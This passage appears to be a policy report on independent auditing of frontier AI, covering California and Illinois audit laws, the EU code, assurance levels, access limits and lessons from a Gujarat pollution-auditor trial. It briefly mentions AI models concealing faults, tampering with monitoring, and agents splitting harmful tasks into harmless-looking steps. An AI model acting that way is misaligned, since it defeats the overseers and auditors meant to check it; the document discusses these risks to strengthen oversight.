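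No developer has to hire a designated auditor, but an earlier version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to do so. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final version, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. This change reduces demand for audits, but it probably also makes them more honest, because developers who wanted protection in court would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

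A later draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would also have had auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law contains no such standard, so an overseer will learn little from even a designated auditor's favourable report until she finds out what the auditor compared the model with.

### What the AB 1405 registry records

From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon might fall outside this definition unless some state law makes the test necessary, so registration may not apply to much of what METR or SecureBio does.

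The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to register its name and contact details, the laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. The auditor must also file a standard operating procedure that cites the standards it applies and explains the basis for "any claims" it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The agency will publish all of this except trade secrets.

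The last item would be the most useful to an overseer, because an auditor that has measured its detection rate can show how it did so. An auditor that makes no claims about its accuracy has nothing to explain, but the overseer can still learn something from the absence of claims. That absence would be more noticeable in a registry where some auditors published their error rates.

Registration doesn't certify competence. The law does not require the agency to test auditors or assess their methods before listing them, and the registry must prominently state that a listing is not an endorsement by the state. As introduced in February 2025, the bill would have required auditors to state which types of AI system they were qualified to audit, according to LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025). The final version dropped this requirement.

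Still, registration comes with duties. Auditors may not audit their own work, or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company within the past 12 months. The team must collectively have the skills the audit needs. Its report must describe the audit's limitations, including any gaps in evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry.

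The state would thus enforce competence mainly through complaints. That should work against an auditor who takes a job with a client in the middle of an audit, since somebody will know about it. It will work poorly against an auditor who misses faults, because a missed fault usually gives nobody a reason to complain. The audit report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it, so an overseer outside the company may never read its paragraph on limitations.

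Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and competence by following their own profession's standards, which require them to be competent for the job. But an accountancy licence is no evidence that its holder can tell whether a model is concealing something, so an overseer should look for other evidence of that skill.

Newsom has also asked a group of experts whether California should require the developers of the most powerful systems to embed evaluators, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. The group's recommendations were due in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

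### Requirements to hire an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 would create demand for auditors by providing for annual audits from 2028. California must have its designation rules ready by 2028 and its registry open by 2029. Yearly audits would gradually give overseers a record of each auditor's work. But if the Illinois requirement takes effect before there are enough good auditors, companies will hire whoever is available.

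A legal duty can also change how companies treat an audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who introduced AB 1405, worries instead that companies will stage voluntary tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent this. Because a company could do either, an overseer learns more from how it responded to an auditor's findings than from whether the audit was compulsory.

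The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators assess the models that pose the most serious risks, including after release. Under the code, these evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate security. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories must use external evaluators only as far as they can find qualified ones. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

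The exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, since the alternative is to hire unqualified ones. But it lets the developer make the first judgement about who is qualified, and a developer that would prefer no outside evaluation has a reason to be too strict. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice, so a signatory could offer a few days with the public version of a model and argue that this was enough.

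### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 is a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, Transluce and five other organisations founded in December 2025, recommends it as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. Brundage and colleagues describe its main requirements. An evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence, and its pay must not depend on its findings. It must be free to choose its own measures, ways of drawing out a model's abilities and criteria for success. Its report should identify the evaluator and state the scope of the work, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

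AEF-1 is a useful filter because an overseer can check most of this by reading the report and its disclosures. An overseer using it would have flagged SecureBio's rushed assessment of GPT-6 Astra, for example. But AEF-1 mainly covers the conditions of an evaluation, so a team with little skill could meet every requirement above if its terms were excellent, and a very good team could fail several because it accepted poor terms.

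### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much readers can conclude from an audit. Each level combines a typical audit length, a depth of access and a degree of independence. The table shows what a reader could conclude from a favourable report at each level, and what could still be wrong.

| Level | Length | Access | What a favourable report supports | What it could miss |
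|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability, and there were no glaring gaps in the safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Part of the models' inner workings; logs, incident records and staff interviews | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; long-running concealment |
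| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | A serious safety gap or a large secret training run is unlikely | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company's claims hold even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

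The levels differ mainly in how much a reader still has to take on the company's word. An auditor at AAL-1 largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving it. AAL-2 might satisfy a reader who thinks the company is careless but honest, but one who suspects a cover-up would need at least AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

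Auditors could already work at AAL-1 when the proposal appeared in January 2026, and it projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. With heavy investment from companies and funders, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The proposal's rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

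METR's embedded work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 on this scale. The team has months inside the company and can talk to staff, but it can't see the models' architecture. An AAL-3 auditor would have full access to the models and the authority to examine anything.

The AAL scale is a much better guide to what an auditor had the chance to find than to how good the auditor is at finding it. Two teams could do AAL-2 audits with the same access and number of months, and one could detect twice as many faults as the other. Brundage and colleagues want somebody to publish measures of audit quality, such as how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Measuring agreement would expose careless work, but auditors who learned the same methods might agree because they miss the same faults. An overseer would learn more from a measured detection rate printed beside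 the audit's level.

Some of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for some caution about the claim that the industry needs many more audits. Their affiliation matters less for the descriptions of the levels, which mostly list what an audit can't show.

### How access limits what an auditor can find

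An auditor can't find a fault in a model it doesn't examine. Suppose a company runs 40 versions of its models, with a 20% chance that exactly one has a serious fault and an 80% chance that none does. An auditor that never misses a fault or raises a false alarm examines eight versions chosen at random. If one of the 40 is faulty, the chance that the eight include it is one in five, so a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 17%.

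A mediocre auditor with access to everything would be more useful. If it examined all 40 versions and found 70% of faults, again with no false alarms, its clean report would lower the chance of a fault to 7%. An overseer may therefore do better with a fairly good evaluator that has broad access than with a brilliant one that has narrow access, at least on questions about the whole company.

Companies run many versions of their systems at once, including research models and staff tools that have more permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may cover only the most visible or best-behaved version. They also describe other ways an audit can be right about what it examined but misleading about the company. A company might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, so the report no longer describes the system in use. Components that are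 safe separately can be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that splits a task into harmless-looking steps. And a company may protect its public product well but leave the trained model easy to steal, so a thief could run it without the safeguards.

More access can also prevent false alarms. An evaluator that tests a model only with its filters off may conclude that the public could use it to plan an attack. If the evaluator can also test the filters and monitoring, it may find that they stop nearly all such attempts.

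Developers have reason to limit access, since an auditor can leak secrets or have them stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where small teams study confidential papers in isolated rooms and take no part in decisions that could exploit what they read. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. A similar rule would be useful for overseers, who have reason to leave a question open when the auditor lacked access, and to be suspicious if the company didn't explain why.

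### When the audited firm pays: the Gujarat experiment

Perhaps the most common worry about auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. The best experimental evidence on this comes from a two-year trial in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state regulator.

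The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and randomly selected the rest for a new one, which worked as follows:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, because the researchers assigned them at random.
- A common pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements properly.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
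- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

The repeat measurements showed that the old system hardly worked. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit.

Among 100 such plants, the auditors would have flagged seven and cleared 93. Even if all seven were violators, 52 of the cleared plants were too. So a plant with a clean report still had a 56% chance of breaking the limit, barely lower than the 59% for plants in general, and the reports were almost useless to the regulator.

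Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. If the 52 false clearances in the example fell by that much, about ten would remain, and a plant with a clean report would have a 20% chance of breaking the limit instead of 56%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

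The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. That is a small effect by the usual convention, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The Gujarat trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. Under the old system, plants both chose and paid their auditors. Taking away the choice may have mattered more than taking away the payment, and the threat of a repeat measurement may have mattered more than either. The trial therefore doesn't prove that auditors become honest once somebody else pays them.

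### What carries over to AI

A common pool would be the easiest part to copy, because it needs only money and somebody to administer it. Random assignment is harder. Any competent auditor in Gujarat could measure the smoke from any chimney, whereas an AI evaluator that is excellent on biological weapons may be useless on concealed misbehaviour. The draw would need at least two evaluators qualified in the same subject, so that a developer couldn't count on getting the most lenient.

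The shortage of auditors is a serious obstacle to assigning them at random. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. They suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills, to take part in audits. Until there are more auditors, an administrator could choose the auditor instead. This would lose the protection of randomness but would still stop the developer from choosing its own auditor.

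Repeat checks work for AI when a second team can measure the same thing again, for example by rerunning a test of programming ability or trying to reach the internet from a test environment. When the model conceals a fault, a second audit provides only another opinion, and the nearest equivalent to the technicians' instruments is a model with a planted fault. Accuracy bonuses also depend on ground truth. Without it, paying auditors for every fault they report would encourage false alarms, and paying them for agreeing with a second auditor would reward making the same mistakes.

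Gujarat's regulator could also fine plants or close them, which gave plants a reason to clean up once the reports became truthful. If nobody has authority over an AI developer, a more truthful audit may change what outsiders believe without changing what the company does.

Any dishonesty among AI evaluators would probably take a different form as well. Many auditors in Gujarat invented or adjusted numbers, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators do this. The more plausible danger is that an evaluator asks a narrow question, softens a sentence or holds a criticism for next time. These are harder to detect by repeating a measurement, because each statement in the report may be true.

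Evaluators also depend on developers for access, and a payment pool would not remove that pressure. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to her that they watch what they say because they hope the companies will invite them back. Even METR, which takes no fees from developers, needs their goodwill to get access. In Gujarat, a plant couldn't avoid an unwelcome auditor by refusing entry. For a pool to have a similar effect in AI, the law would also have to require developers to admit whichever evaluator the pool sends.

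### The case for developer-funded audits, and the alternatives

There are decent arguments for letting developers pay for audits. They create the risk, so it seems fair for them to pay for checking it, and they can do so now, while governments are still designing a levy. A developer that wants to know about its faults also has a reason to hire a good auditor. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, lists extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessments.

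Companies in other industries pay for their own audits too, but in the United States the auditors of listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals. The board sets standards, inspects audits and can punish auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation and perhaps to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. These second audits would be similar to Gujarat's repeat checks, but developers would still pay for their audits.

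Without such a body, the precedents are worse. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. To limit the pressure to please clients, other professions question an auditor's independence once a single client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below those thresholds. If it worked only for five leading developers and each paid the same, each would supply 20% of its fees.

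Siegel-Singh would have companies and governments pay into a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including an industry levy, fees from businesses that use AI in high-risk work, and insurers. They don't recommend a particular funding model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they think someone other than the audited company should fund an AAL-3 audit.

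Insurers have a reason to assess risks carefully, because they lose money if they underestimate them, but only when they cover the losses. A policy might pay for a customer's corrupted database, and the insurer would then care a great deal about how often a model corrupts databases. No policy is likely to cover the full damage from an engineered pandemic, so an insurer would have less reason to pay for a careful answer to the head of safety's question about biological weapons, and public funding suits that question better.

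The amounts are manageable. If a continuous audit cost $5 million a year, in line with the estimate for the top two levels, a pool could cover ten developers for a year with $50 million. Donors recently promised more than that to METR alone.

Choosing who runs the pool may be harder than filling it. An industry body could steer work away from critical evaluators, while a government could cut the budget after an inconvenient finding or struggle to match the salaries good evaluators can earn at the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their oversight board have several funding sources and many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that more than one government be able to appoint and remove members. The same design could suit the body that assigns and pays the auditors.
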